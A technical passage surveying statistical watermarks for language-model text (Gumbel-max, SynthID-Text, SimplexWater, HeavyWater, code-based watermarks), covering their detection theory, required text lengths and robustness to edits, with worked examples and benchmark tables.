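The rule does not involve Q, but the secret's distribution depends on it, so a detector needs the model as well as the key and the text to regenerate the secret. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that the detector receives the secret directly.

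A watermark can keep both the uniform secret and the simple equality rule, but its detector will then usually catch almost nothing, because a secret drawn uniformly from all possible texts is almost always gibberish that the model would never write. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, the false-positive rate for T tokens is about 10⁻⁴ᵀ, far below any α a provider would need.

### From existence proofs to a working sampler

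He et al. describe their constructions as mainly existential. They assign secret values to complete texts of a fixed length, and the number of such texts grows exponentially with that length. A language model generates one token at a time, and the length of its output usually isn't known in advance.

The optimal test of Huang and colleagues has a practical version for a detector that has both the model and the prompt. The key supplies all the randomness the model uses to write a text, so the detector runs the model again with the same key and flags the text only if the two outputs are identical. A single edited word therefore defeats the basic version. To keep false alarms rare, the detector flags a matching text whose probability Q(x) is above α only with probability α/Q(x). Huang and colleagues suggest using this test to screen training datasets that list each prompt beside its response.

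An earlier conference paper, *Theoretically Grounded Framework for LLM Watermarking* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2024), applied the designed secret to one token at a time. At each step, the secret is token x with probability min(Q(x), 0.2) and is otherwise blank. The detector counts the tokens that match their secrets. To recreate the secrets, it runs a smaller model on the text without the prompt, for example Llama2-7B for text from Llama2-13B. If the smaller model approximates the original poorly, the signal weakens, but the cap still limits the probability that a human author's token matches to at most 0.2.

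On 200-token texts from Llama2-13B, the method caught 99.8% of news articles and 99.7% of answers to long-form questions at a 1% false-positive rate. Gumbel-max caught 99.3% and 99.1%, and red-green 99.1% and 97.4%. These rates are too close to 100% to separate the methods well. He and colleagues report a larger advantage at much lower false-positive rates, but their detector is less convenient because it needs more than the key.

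### What a detector loses without the model

Huang and colleagues define a model-agnostic watermark more strictly than He and colleagues. They require the set of flagged texts to have the same distribution for every model, so that a key alone is enough to generate the set. The set that performs best in the worst case is a random one containing a fraction α of all possible texts, similar to a green list but made of whole texts instead of tokens.

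Not knowing the model weakens detection when the model has only a few likely answers. Suppose it has 100 equally likely answers and α = 0.01. If the detector knows the model, the lowest possible share of missed texts is zero. If it doesn't, it flags a random 1% of all texts. With probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, these include none of the 100 answers, and the detector misses whatever the model writes. Huang and colleagues prove that this is the worst case, and that for small α, not knowing the model adds at most about 1/e, or 0.37, to the share of missed texts.

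With 1,000 equally likely answers, the corresponding probability is 0.00004. A long text has so many plausible versions that the penalty becomes negligible. But the proof only shows that a suitable coupling exists, and a sampler would have to plan the whole text to use it.

### How much text low entropy requires

Entropy is the average of −log Q(x) over a token's possible values, here in natural units. Aaronson's analysis of Gumbel-max, and several later analyses of other watermarks, found that the required text length grows as 1/h² when each token has entropy h. For tokens drawn independently from the same distribution, Huang and colleagues prove that the best watermark needs only about

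$$n \approx \frac{\log(1/h)}{h}\,\Big(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1b\Big)$$

tokens, where b is the allowed share of missed texts. This ignores constants and factors that depend on the vocabulary's size. The rate is the same with or without knowledge of the model.

The factor log(1/h) comes from rare tokens. Suppose the model writes an unusual token with probability q and a predictable one otherwise. Without unusual tokens, everybody would write the same text, so detection requires a text long enough to contain some, which means on the order of 1/q tokens. For small q, the entropy h is about q log(1/q), so 1/q is roughly log(1/h)/h. When q falls from 0.01 to 0.001, h falls from 0.056 to 0.0079, so log(1/h)/h grows about 12-fold, while 1/h² grows 50-fold.

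The correlated channel can benefit from the same effect if k suits the text. In the worst case for λ = 0.99, the match test needs about 95,500 tokens to catch half of the watermarked texts at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 with k = 2, but only about 1,000 with k = 100. However, k = 100 performs poorly elsewhere. With two equally likely tokens, the test still needs about 1,000 tokens to catch half of the texts with k = 100, compared with 38 for k = 2.

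Huang and colleagues measured how many tokens the optimal test needed on average at α = 0.02, using Llama2-7B-chat on the MarkMyWords watermarking benchmark. For the earlier watermarks, they used figures published in 2023 by Piet and colleagues, who created the benchmark. Lower temperatures make the model more predictable.

| Watermark | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
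| Red-green | 63 | 77 | 136 |
| Gumbel-max | 890 | 190 | 93 |
| Optimal test | 60.5 | 24 | 15 |

Red-green does well at low temperature because it distorts Q. At temperature 0 the model has no randomness left, so no distortion-free watermark can work, but red-green still needed only 65 tokens. The optimal test had access to the model and the prompt, which the others did not need, and it had no protection against edits. The table therefore shows how much room for improvement there is, not which watermark to deploy.

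Entropy matters in the same way when a watermark marks an agent's decisions instead of its words. *TRACE* (2026) proves that, for its watermark, each decision's expected score exceeds the baseline by at least half the decision's entropy. A decision with only one possible outcome adds nothing. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks with 23 to 25 decisions each, pooling the evidence across tasks gave z-scores between 94 and 103. On ToolBench, where a task had only about 1.4 usable groups of decisions, the z-score was about 4.5.

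### A Gumbel-max detector for rare tokens

Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, gets close to the better rate with an ordinary token-by-token sampler. He leaves Gumbel-max unchanged and replaces the detector's score. Where Aaronson adds up −log(1 − U) for the secret number U of each token, Lattimore adds up

$$\min\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt c},\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-U}}\right),\qquad c=\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{n},$$

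and subtracts the average for ordinary text, 2 − √c.

Gumbel-max picks a token of small probability q only when its U is very close to 1, typically about q away. For q = 0.01, Aaronson's score is about 4.6 and Lattimore's is about 10. For q = 0.0001, they are about 9.2 and 100, provided the cap 1/√c is high enough. Lattimore's score therefore gives much more weight to rare tokens, which provide most of the evidence in predictable text. The cap stops a single chance high score in a human text from deciding the result.

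If every position has an unusual token with probability q, the new detector needs about log(n) log(1/α)/q tokens. Lattimore shows that no detector that adds up scores with thin tails can match this. Such detectors, including Aaronson's and SynthID-Text's, need a length proportional to 1/h², up to logarithmic factors.

Average entropy alone doesn't determine the required length. Suppose instead that a share q of positions offers two equally likely tokens and the rest are forced. Without information about which positions are open, a detector needs about 1/q² tokens, or 10,000 at q = 0.01, ignoring logarithmic factors. Lattimore proves that this length is nearly unavoidable for a detector without the model if the sampler chooses each token using only that token's secret number and the current next-token distribution. A rough surrogate model could identify the open positions, which would reduce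 the length to about 1/q, or 100 tokens.

Lattimore also questions whether minimax optimality is the right goal. Li and colleagues derived a detector for Gumbel-max that is optimal against the least favourable next-token distribution whose likeliest token stays below a chosen limit. Lattimore points out that this leaves open how efficient the detector is on the distributions in a particular text. His own bounds depend on those distributions. The same concern applies to the worst-case score of Tsur and colleagues, which can favour a small k even when the text would support a larger one. It doesn't apply to the floor of He and colleagues, which depends on the actual Q.

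Lattimore published no experiments, but he mentions that in brief tests the new score beat Aaronson's on artificial examples and did slightly worse on language data. He suspects that the extra logarithmic factor or the constants explain this mismatch between theory and practice.

### The cost of a detector without secret randomness

Distortion becomes unavoidable if the detector uses a fixed rule that flags certain texts and never changes. He, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Watermark Generation under Type I and Type II Errors*, calculated the smallest possible distortion for such a detector. If it flags a share α of the model's ordinary output and misses a share b of the watermarked output, the two distributions must differ by a total variation of at least

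$$1-\alpha-b.$$

With α = 0.01 and b = 0.05, this is 0.94. The watermark has to raise the probability of the flagged texts from 1% to 95%, and 0.94 is the minimum for any change of that size. A watermark reaches this minimum if it multiplies the probability of every flagged text by 95 and reduces all the others by a common factor. Software can do this without retraining the model. It draws complete texts until it accepts one, always accepting a flagged text and accepting an unflagged one with probability about 0.0005. This would take 95 drafts per answer on average.

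He, Xu and colleagues also derive a bound for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-ratio between the watermarked and original probabilities:

$$(1-b)\log\frac{1-b}{\alpha}+b\log\frac{b}{1-\alpha}.$$

For the same error rates it is about 4.2. This total doesn't grow with the length of the text, so over 200 tokens it averages about 0.02 per token. The two measures give different impressions because a total variation of 0.94 means a test can separate the distributions well, not that individual texts read badly.

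A distortion-free watermark avoids the bound only because its distortions cancel when averaged over the secret. Fixing the secret fixes the detector's rule, so the text must then be distorted by at least 1 − α − b, on average over secrets. He, Xu and colleagues object that in a real system the secret comes from a key and a deterministic function, so the theory of He and colleagues leaves out some loss of fidelity. If the function is a good pseudorandom one and its inputs never repeat, nobody without the key could feasibly detect that loss. The objection has force when contexts repeat, because the same distortion then recurs instead of averaging out.

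A fixed rule also gives a weaker guarantee to human authors. Its false-positive rate of α holds for texts drawn from the model's distribution. A person who writes one of the flagged texts will be accused every time, whereas with a fresh secret the probability of a false accusation is at most α for any text.

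## Scores richer than match or mismatch

The match test gives a token a score of 1 if its label equals the secret value and 0 if it doesn't. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, by the research group that proposed the correlated channel, replaces this rule with a table f, where f(x, s) is the score of token x when the secret value is s. The detector adds up the tokens' scores from the table, so it still needs neither the model nor Q. The sampler has to make high scores as likely as possible without changing Q.

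### Optimal transport and Sinkhorn's algorithm

Let P(x, s) be the joint probability of token x and secret s. The sampler looks for

$$\max_P \sum_{x,s} P(x,s)\,f(x,s)\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_s P(x,s)=Q(x),\quad \sum_x P(x,s)=\tfrac1k .$$

Finding the coupling with the highest expected score is an optimal transport problem. Each token x supplies exactly Q(x), every secret value must receive 1/k, and each unit sent from x to s scores f(x, s). The fixed supply makes every solution distortion-free. The correlated channel's coupling is the best one for the match score, but other score tables have different best couplings, which usually have no formula.

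Solving the problem exactly for every token would take too long. Sinkhorn's algorithm solves an easier version that adds ε times the entropy of P to the score, which rewards plans that spread probability out.

1. Fill a table with the numbers $e^{f(x,s)/\varepsilon}$.
2. Multiply each row by whatever factor makes it add up to Q(x).
3. Multiply each column by whatever factor makes it add up to 1/k. This disturbs the row sums slightly.
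4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the row sums are close enough to Q.
5. Take the column for the current secret, multiply it by k, and draw the token from it.

A smaller ε brings the plan closer to the true optimum but takes more rounds. For two groups with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, the optimal plan's match rate is 0.95. Sinkhorn's algorithm gives 0.87 at ε = 0.5 and 0.95 at ε = 0.05, the value used in the experiments. Each round takes about mk multiplications. To reduce m, the software first keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 99.9% of the probability.

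### Binary scores as a code

Suppose that every score is 0 or 1, so that each token's row is a string of k bits. The hardest distributions have only two tokens, a likely one with probability λ and a rare one with probability 1 − λ. All the sampler can do is choose the secret values at which it writes the rare token. Let $D_s$ be the rare token's score minus the likely token's score at secret s. The average score then exceeds that of ordinary text by

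$$\text{gap}=(1-\lambda)\Big(\mathbb{E}[D_S \mid \text{rare token written}]-\mathbb{E}[D_S]\Big).$$

If the two rows are identical, $D_s$ is always zero and so is the gap. The sampler can gain only if the rows differ, and their Hamming distance is the number of places where they do. A good score table is therefore a good code, a set of m strings in which every pair is far apart.

If the likely token scores 1 at all d places where the rows differ, $D_S$ averages −d/k over all secrets. The sampler can raise this average to zero by writing the rare token only where the scores tie, which gives a gap of (1 − λ)d/k. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* treats this as the worst case, where d is the smallest distance between any two rows.

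How large can d/k be? A column with a ones separates a(m − a) pairs of tokens, which is at most m²/4 of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs. No column separates more than a share m/(2(m − 1)) of the pairs, so the closest pair cannot differ in a larger share of columns than that. Coding theorists call this the Plotkin bound. It gives

$$\text{gap}\le\frac{m(1-\lambda)}{2(m-1)} .$$

SimplexWater uses the simplex code, which attains the Plotkin bound. It numbers the tokens from 0 to m − 1 and the secrets from 1 to m − 1, in binary. To score a token, it multiplies each bit of the token's number by the corresponding bit of the secret and adds the products. The score is 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even, a step the published formula omits. The table below shows the scores for four drinks.

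| Token | s = 01 | s = 10 | s = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| milk (00) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tea (01) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| coffee (10) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| water (11) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each column is a set of partition bits that labels half the tokens 1, and the secret selects the column. Any two rows differ in two of the three columns, a fraction of ⅔, which equals m/(2(m − 1)) for m = 4.

If Q gives tea 0.5, coffee 0.3, water 0.15 and milk 0.05, one optimal plan leads to these sampling probabilities.

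| Token | If s = 01 | If s = 10 | If s = 11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| coffee | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.30 |
| water | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| milk | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |

Tea, coffee and water appear only where they score 1. The average score is 0.95, compared with 0.63 if the secret had no influence.

### Comparison with the correlated channel

The correlated channel with two equal-sized groups already attains the same bound, so SimplexWater does not improve on it by this criterion. The two tokens get different labels with probability m/(2(m − 1)), and when they do, the match rate exceeds ½ by 1 − λ, so the average gap is m(1 − λ)/(2(m − 1)).

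SimplexWater can do better because it has more freedom in placing the rare token. The correlated channel solves a separate coupling problem for each partition and preserves Q within each one, while SimplexWater preserves Q only on average over all columns. To compare the methods, a label that matches the correlated channel's secret bit counts as a score of 1. With a large vocabulary and λ = 0.9, the four combinations of scores below are about equally common for two tokens with ordinary rows.

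| Scores of the likely and the rare token | Rare token's probability, correlated channel | Rare token's probability, SimplexWater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Both columns average 0.1, so the two methods write the rare token equally often. Half of the correlated channel's uses of it fall where the two scores tie, which doesn't raise the score. SimplexWater uses it only in the columns where it does. This raises the average score from 0.55 to 0.60, doubling the gap above the 0.50 of ordinary text. Reaching an expected z-score of 3.09 then takes about 239 tokens instead of 955. The two methods have the same gap at λ = 0.5, and SimplexWater's is twice as large from about λ = 0.75 upward.

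A doubled gap is possible because the bound isn't a true ceiling. The published proof assumes that the likely token may score 1 wherever the two rows differ, but a code can be designed to avoid this. With the all-zero row removed from the four-drink table, every remaining pair has a gap of 0.1 at λ = 0.9, which is above the bound of 0.075 for three tokens. The correct ceiling for the worst-case gap is 1 − λ. To see this, let the rare token be the one with at least as many ones in its row. Then $D_S$ averages at least zero over all secrets, and it can't exceed 1 where the rare token is written.

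The all-zero row is also a weakness in SimplexWater itself. If milk has probability 0.9 and tea 0.1, the four-drink table gives a gap of only 0.033, half the bound. With a vocabulary of thousands of tokens, this gap is almost exactly (1 − λ)/2, and the problem affects only one token. Leaving that row unused would avoid it.

Because of its extra freedom, SimplexWater must keep its choice of partition secret. The correlated channel's labels, by contrast, can be public because Q is preserved within each partition.

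### HeavyWater and the value of rare high scores

HeavyWater fills the table with continuous random scores. The software draws them once from a log-normal distribution and rescales each row to have mean 0 and variance 1. The secret selects one of 1,024 columns at each token.

With many columns and only two possible tokens, the sampler writes the rare token exactly where its advantage $D_s$ is largest. The gap is then 1 − λ times the average of the highest 1 − λ share of the differences. At λ = 0.99, only the top 1% of differences matter. This is why a heavy-tailed distribution, which produces occasional very high scores, helps when the choice is nearly forced. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* states the same limit as

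$$\int_{1-\lambda}^{1}F^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the difference between two independent scores.

The length of text required also depends on how much the scores vary by chance, so the following table divides each two-token gap by the standard deviation of the scores in ordinary text. Doubling this ratio cuts the required length to a quarter.

| Score | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.99 |
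|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated channel, k = 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| SimplexWater, without the all-zero row | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Normal | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.038 |
| Gumbel | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.044 |
| Exponential | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.049 |
| Correlated channel, k = 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.030 |

The exponential distribution has the heaviest tail of the three continuous distributions. It does best of the three at λ = 0.9 and 0.99 but worst at λ = 0.5, so the paper's general claim that heavier tails give larger gaps holds only for predictable tokens. The last row shows that a plain match test can also have a heavy tail. With k = 10, an accidental match is rare, so a match counts for three standard deviations. At λ = 0.9, this test needs less text than SimplexWater, even though SimplexWater's raw gap is slightly larger.

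In theory, scores from a Gamma distribution gave the largest gap among the common families the group compared. In practice, log-normal scores detected best.

### Gumbel-max as a limiting case

Optimal transport reduces to a simple rule as the number of columns grows without limit. Each token x has an offset $\alpha_x$, and at secret s the sampler picks the token with the largest $f(x,s)-\alpha_x$. The offsets are set so that the sampler picks each token x for a fraction Q(x) of the secrets.

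If the scores follow a Gumbel distribution, the handicap is −log Q(x), so the sampler writes the token with the largest log Q(x) + G, where G is the token's score. A Gumbel score can be generated from a uniform random number U as G = −log(−log U). The sampler then picks the token with the largest $U^{1/Q(x)}$, which is the rule used by the Gumbel-max watermark.

The winning value of log Q(x) + G has the same distribution as a single Gumbel score, whatever Q is, so the gap between the winner's average G and an ordinary token's is the average of −log Q(x), which is the entropy of Q. For probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.325, and dividing by the Gumbel standard deviation of 1.28 gives the 0.25 in the table. Aaronson's detector adds up −log(1 − U) instead of G, but the two are almost equal when U is close to 1.

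### Tilting

Both new watermarks can accept some distortion to make detection easier. After solving the transport problem, SimplexWater multiplies the probability of each token that scores 1 by (1 + δ) and that of each token that scores 0 by (1 − δ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. HeavyWater does the same, with positive and negative scores in place of 1 and 0.

In the four-drink example with δ = 0.2, the probability of milk drops from 0.05 to 0.034 when s = 01 and from 0.10 to 0.069 when s = 10. Averaged over the secrets, milk appears 3.4% of the time instead of 5%. Tokens with an all-zero row lose probability most often. Other tokens gain or lose probability depending on the column, but in general these changes don't cancel either.

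### Tests on questions and code

The group tested both watermarks on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. The models answered finance questions from Finance-QA and completed code from the LCC dataset, generating 300 tokens each time. Most runs took the secret from a counter instead of hashing earlier words, which removes the problem of repeated windows and makes the conditions more favourable than a deployed watermark would face.

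Among the watermarks without distortion, HeavyWater had the lowest p-values. SimplexWater did better than the correlated channel and red-green, which also use binary scores. The comparison also included Gumbel-max, SynthID-Text with 15 layers, and an inverse-transform watermark by Kuditipudi and colleagues. With Llama2-7B on the finance questions, HeavyWater and SimplexWater needed the fewest tokens on average to reach p = 0.001. Mild tilting strengthened both further. In a separate test on code, keeping red-green's hashing but using the new watermarks' scores and sampling rules raised −log₁₀ p by up to 250%.

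*HeavyWater and SimplexWater* also reports results on four WaterBench tasks, but those results don't include the correlated channel or SynthID-Text. The numbers below are −log₁₀ p, so 3 means p = 0.001 and higher is better.

| Task | HeavyWater | SimplexWater | Gumbel-max | Red-green, δ = 1 | Red-green, δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | 8.09 | 4.99 | 8.01 | 1.46 | 7.08 |
| News summaries | 3.49 | 2.70 | 3.17 | 0.96 | 3.78 |
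| Knowledge memorization | 1.61 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Knowledge understanding | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

HeavyWater's lead over Gumbel-max is small here, and SimplexWater is far behind Gumbel-max on long-form questions. In Tsur and colleagues' earlier WaterBench run, the correlated channel with k = 3 reached z = 4.20 on long-form questions, or 4.9 on this scale, which is close to SimplexWater's result. But red-green scored higher in that run than in this one, so the comparison is rough.

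Gumbel-max's p-values also come from an exact formula, while HeavyWater's rely on the normal approximation. The group found this approximation very accurate at 300 tokens, but it underestimates very small p-values when scores are skewed. For a sum of 300 exponential scores, the approximation gives 10⁻⁸ when the true p-value is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, an error larger than HeavyWater's lead on long-form questions.

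A conference poster for *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* adds a test of whether generated programs work, measured as the percentage of problems solved in at least one of five or ten attempts.

| Attempts | No watermark | Red-green | Gumbel-max | SimplexWater | HeavyWater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 20.7 | 19.5 | 20.5 | 22.7 | 18.9 |
| Ten | 28.1 | 23.2 | 25.6 | 25.3 | 27.8 |

The order changes between the two rows, which suggests that chance accounts for much of the difference.

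The new watermarks are slower. On Llama2-7B, SimplexWater, HeavyWater and SynthID-Text increased generation time by about 30%, compared with about 10% for red-green, Gumbel-max and the inverse-transform watermark.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

SynthID-Text gets a richer score by applying many random partitions to the same token. In the version with binary scores, the key and the preceding tokens determine L fair bits for every token in the vocabulary, one per layer. Dathathri and colleagues call the sampling method a tournament.

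1. Draw 2ᴸ candidate tokens from Q, with repeats allowed.
2. Pair them at random. In each pair, the candidate with the higher bit in layer 1 survives, and a coin toss settles ties.
3. Pair the survivors and compare their bits in layer 2.
4. Continue until one candidate remains, and write it.

With 30 layers this would take more than a billion candidates, so the software calculates the outcome directly. If $g_x$ is the bit of token x and G is the total probability of tokens with bit 1, one layer changes the probability P(x) to

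$$P(x)\,(1+g_x-G).$$

A candidate with bit 1 beats every opponent with bit 0 and wins half its ties with opponents that have bit 1, which gives the factor 2 − G. A candidate with bit 0 wins only half its ties with opponents that have bit 0, which gives 1 − G. Since $g_x$ and G both average ½, each layer leaves the distribution unchanged on average. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the theorem that this holds for any number of layers with independent bits.

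A single layer is gentler than the correlated channel. If coffee and water have bit 1 in the original four-drink example, G is 0.45 and the layer raises coffee from 0.30 to 0.465. Under the correlated channel, a secret bit of 1 raises it to 0.60. Averaged over random bits, the written token has bit 1 with probability

$$\frac34-\frac14\sum_x P(x)^2,$$

which is 0.66 for the four drinks, compared with a match rate of 0.75 for the correlated channel with independent labels. But the tournament's detector gets a bit from every layer, so one token can supply up to 30 of them.

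These bits aren't equally informative. The first layer concentrates the distribution, which leaves less choice in the second. In the drinks example, the average drops from 0.659 in layer 1 to 0.647 in layer 2 and keeps falling towards ½. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes a detector that gives later layers less weight for this reason. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) reports that this weighting performs about as well as a plain average, especially at high temperatures.

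In ordinary text, the plain average is approximately normally distributed, which gives a formula for its false-positive rate. The Bayesian detector that SynthID-Text uses in practice has no such formula, and *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) calibrates it separately for each key. *MirrorMark* (2026) notes that the tournament keeps some ordinary randomness during generation, so the same prompt and key can lead to different tokens, which isn't possible with Gumbel-max.

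### Why weaker layers can make a stronger stack

If each layer uses up some of the randomness, making every layer as strong as possible may be a mistake. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Haste, Less Speed*, prove that no distortion-free layer can increase entropy on average. The original distribution is a mixture of the watermarked ones, and a mixture has at least as much entropy as its components do on average. They also prove that no such layer can increase, on average, the expected share of favoured tokens in the next layer.

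Their remedy is to apply each layer at less than full strength. The layer outputs w times the watermarked distribution plus (1 − w) times its input distribution. This remains distortion-free for any w between 0 and 1 and leaves more entropy for later layers.

They tested w = 0.8 on SynthID-Text with 30 layers and on five stacked layers of the sampler they published in 2025. That sampler uses the correlated channel's coupling, here with 20 groups. The table shows the percentage of watermarked texts detected at a 0.1% false-positive rate, using 150 tokens of ordinary web text.

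| Stack and model | Full strength | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1 | 79.7 |
| SynthID-Text, Mistral-7B | 73.1 | 78.8 |
| Five coupling layers, Llama-3.2-3B | 77.2 | 78.5 |
| Five coupling layers, Mistral-7B | 78.5 | 82.2 |

With 250 tokens the improvements shrank to between 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points, partly because detection was already above 90%.

The effect of lowering the watermark strength w depends on the number of stacked layers. At a false-positive rate of 0.01% with 250 tokens from Llama-3.2-3B, a single coupling layer detected 86.6% of texts at full strength and 77.1% at w = 0.8. With five layers, detection was 91.8% at full strength and 93.7% at w = 0.8. Extra layers can also reduce detection at full strength. For SynthID-Text on Mistral-7B, going from 25 to 30 layers lowered detection from 85.5% to 83.2% at full strength but raised it from 85.3%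 to 87.4% at w = 0.8. Chen and colleagues weight every layer equally when calculating z, so a late layer with little signal adds about as much noise as an early one.

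## Surviving edits: error-correcting codes and diluted signals

So far the detector has received the text exactly as the model wrote it. If someone replaces a token, agreement drops to chance level at that token's position and at later positions whose windows include it.

Deletions do less harm than replacements. If an editor deletes 20% of the tokens at random, a one-token window is still correct for 80% of the remaining tokens. If the editor replaces 20% instead, a position keeps its signal only when both the token and its predecessor are unchanged, which happens 0.8² = 64% of the time. When a share s of positions keeps the signal, the excess of matches is multiplied by s, so the detector needs 1/s² times as much text, or 2.4 times as much at 64%. With a four-token window, the same replacements leave 33% of positions intact, and the detector needs about nine times as much text.

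### The robust binary code watermark

Chao and colleagues combine a short window with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits to a message so that a decoder can recover it even if some bits flip.

1. Give every token in the vocabulary a fixed, randomly chosen string of 16 to 18 bits.
2. Take the first five bits of the preceding token's string and flip some of them according to a secret five-bit string. The result is the message.
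3. Encode the message as a codeword of 12 bits.
4. Generate the first 12 bits of the next token's string one at a time, sending each bit of the codeword through the correlated binary sampling channel.
5. Draw the remaining bits in the ordinary way, and write the token that has this string.

In step 4, the software first computes the probability q that the next bit is 1, given the bits it has already chosen. It then takes the codeword bit Y and a fresh random number U between 0 and 1, and writes a 1 if ((1 − Y) + U)/2 is at most q. When Y is a fair bit, this quantity is uniform between 0 and 1, so the model's probability q is preserved. If Y = 1, the quantity falls in the lower half of the range, and the software writes a 1 with probability min(2q, 1). If Y = 0, it writes a 0 with probability min(2 − 2q, 1). The two bits therefore agree with probability

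$$\tfrac12\big[\min(2q,1)+\min(2-2q,1)\big]=1-\left|\tfrac12-q\right|.$$

With two groups, the correlated channel's match rate is ½ plus the probability of the smaller group. Here, the groups are the tokens whose next bit is 0 and those whose next bit is 1. The smaller group has probability ½ − |½ − q|, so the two rates are equal. The conditional probabilities are equal too, which makes each step a correlated channel with k = 2.

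Tsur and colleagues group tokens by labels redrawn at every position, whereas here the groups come from a bit string that is fixed for each token. Suppose the model is choosing between two equally likely tokens. The first bit where their strings differ always matches its secret bit, while every other bit is forced and matches half the time. The choice yields half a match more than chance however many bits the detector counts, but every extra bit adds noise. If the detector counts n bits per token with equal weight, the excess is 1/√n standard deviations per token, or 0.5 for n = 4 and 0.29 for n = 12. Random labels also give 0.5, because they separate the two tokens half the time. When thousands of tokens are equally likely, all n bits can match, and four bits give 2 standard deviations per token, compared with 1 for a single random label.

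With four bits, one in 16 pairs of tokens has identical bits, so choosing between the two tokens never carries a signal. With 12 bits, this happens to one in 4,096 pairs.

For each pair of neighbouring tokens, the detector computes the message from the first token, decodes the first 12 bits of the second, and counts how many of the five message bits agree. In ordinary text each bit agrees half the time. A text of 150 tokens has 149 pairs and 745 message bits, and a binomial test turns the number of agreements into a p-value.

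### How much the code helps

Let h be the average entropy of the model's bits, where a fair coin has h = 1 and a forced bit has h = 0. Chao and colleagues prove that the average share of bits that disagree with the codeword satisfies

$$\frac{1-h}{2}\ \le\ \text{mismatch rate}\ \le\ \frac{\sqrt{1-h^2}}{2}.$$

At an average entropy of h = 0.5 per bit, between 25% and 43% of the bits disagree with the codeword. The mismatch rate is 25% when half the bits are fair coins and the rest are forced. It is 39% when every bit is equally uncertain, with probabilities of 0.11 and 0.89. The same total entropy gives a stronger signal when it is concentrated in a few bits. A token with two bits of entropy, as in a free choice among four words, has an h of about 0.12 over a 17-bit string, and between 44% and 50% of its bits disagree with the codeword.

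That is far too many errors for exact decoding. The code is linear, meaning each codeword bit is the parity of some of the message bits, and no linear code that turns 5 bits into 12 can always correct more than one flipped bit. Chao and colleagues' theorem on exact recovery of the codeword requires h above 0.94 for a linear code of this size. Their detector instead uses belief propagation, which estimates the likeliest value of each bit from the redundancy in the codeword, assuming that 35% of bits flip. On 30-token texts, this detected 34.4% of watermarked responses, compared with 5.2% for exact decoding.

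Error correction itself contributes little. A version that sends the message bits without redundancy detected 30.5% of the 30-token texts with four bits, 35.6% with six and 16.3% with twelve. At 150 tokens, the six-bit version without redundancy detected 78.0% and the code 80.4%. The code's main benefit seems to be that it can use a token's later bits without letting their noise dilute the result.

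### Detection after editing

Chao and colleagues generated 100 responses to each of ten writing prompts with the base version of Llama-3-8B, edited them, and counted a text as detected if its p-value was below one in a million. The table gives the percentage detected at 150 tokens. "Codewords by position" is a baseline that uses the same code but takes its codewords from a fixed secret sequence instead of the preceding token.

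| Edit | Binary code | Without error correction | Codewords by position | Red-green, δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 85.8 |
| 20% of tokens replaced | 59.0 | 51.3 | 41.5 | 49.8 |
| 20% of tokens deleted | 67.9 | 60.4 | 0.0 | 64.2 |
| 50% of tokens deleted | 18.4 | 9.9 | 0.0 | 10.5 |
| Translated to Russian and back | 48.6 | 44.5 | 0.8 | 35.5 |
| Paraphrased by the same model | 37.6 | 37.2 | 15.8 | 31.9 |
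| Paraphrased by GPT-4o | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Deletions hurt the binary code less than replacements do, as the calculation for a one-token window predicts, but they defeat the position-based method by misaligning every later codeword. Replacements should favour the position-based method, since replacing a token doesn't change the secrets used for its neighbours. At 30 tokens, the position-based method did detect more of the texts with replacements, 9.9% against 4.6% for the binary code. At 150 tokens the binary code detected more, possibly because the tokenizer splits the edited text differently, which can shift the positions.

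No method survived paraphrasing by GPT-4o. A base model is also a favourable test, because its output is less predictable than a chatbot's. On the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, the binary code detected only 38.8% of unedited 150-token texts, even at a much more lenient p-value threshold of 1%. Red-green with δ = 2 detected 52.9%, though it introduces distortion.

The false-positive rate is also less certain than a threshold of one in a million suggests. Chao and colleagues compared the p-values with actual false alarms on 1,000 unwatermarked responses and found close agreement, but a sample of that size cannot confirm such a low rate. The secret also repeats often, because five-bit messages allow only 32 codewords and the same preceding token always leads to the same one. So Chao and colleagues describe their watermark as distortion-free for each block of tokens, not for a whole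 response.

### Pseudorandom codes

Christ and Gunn avoid this repetition by using a pseudorandom code to generate a new codeword for each response. The codewords look random to anyone without the key. The difficulty is detecting a codeword without a stored copy to compare it with.

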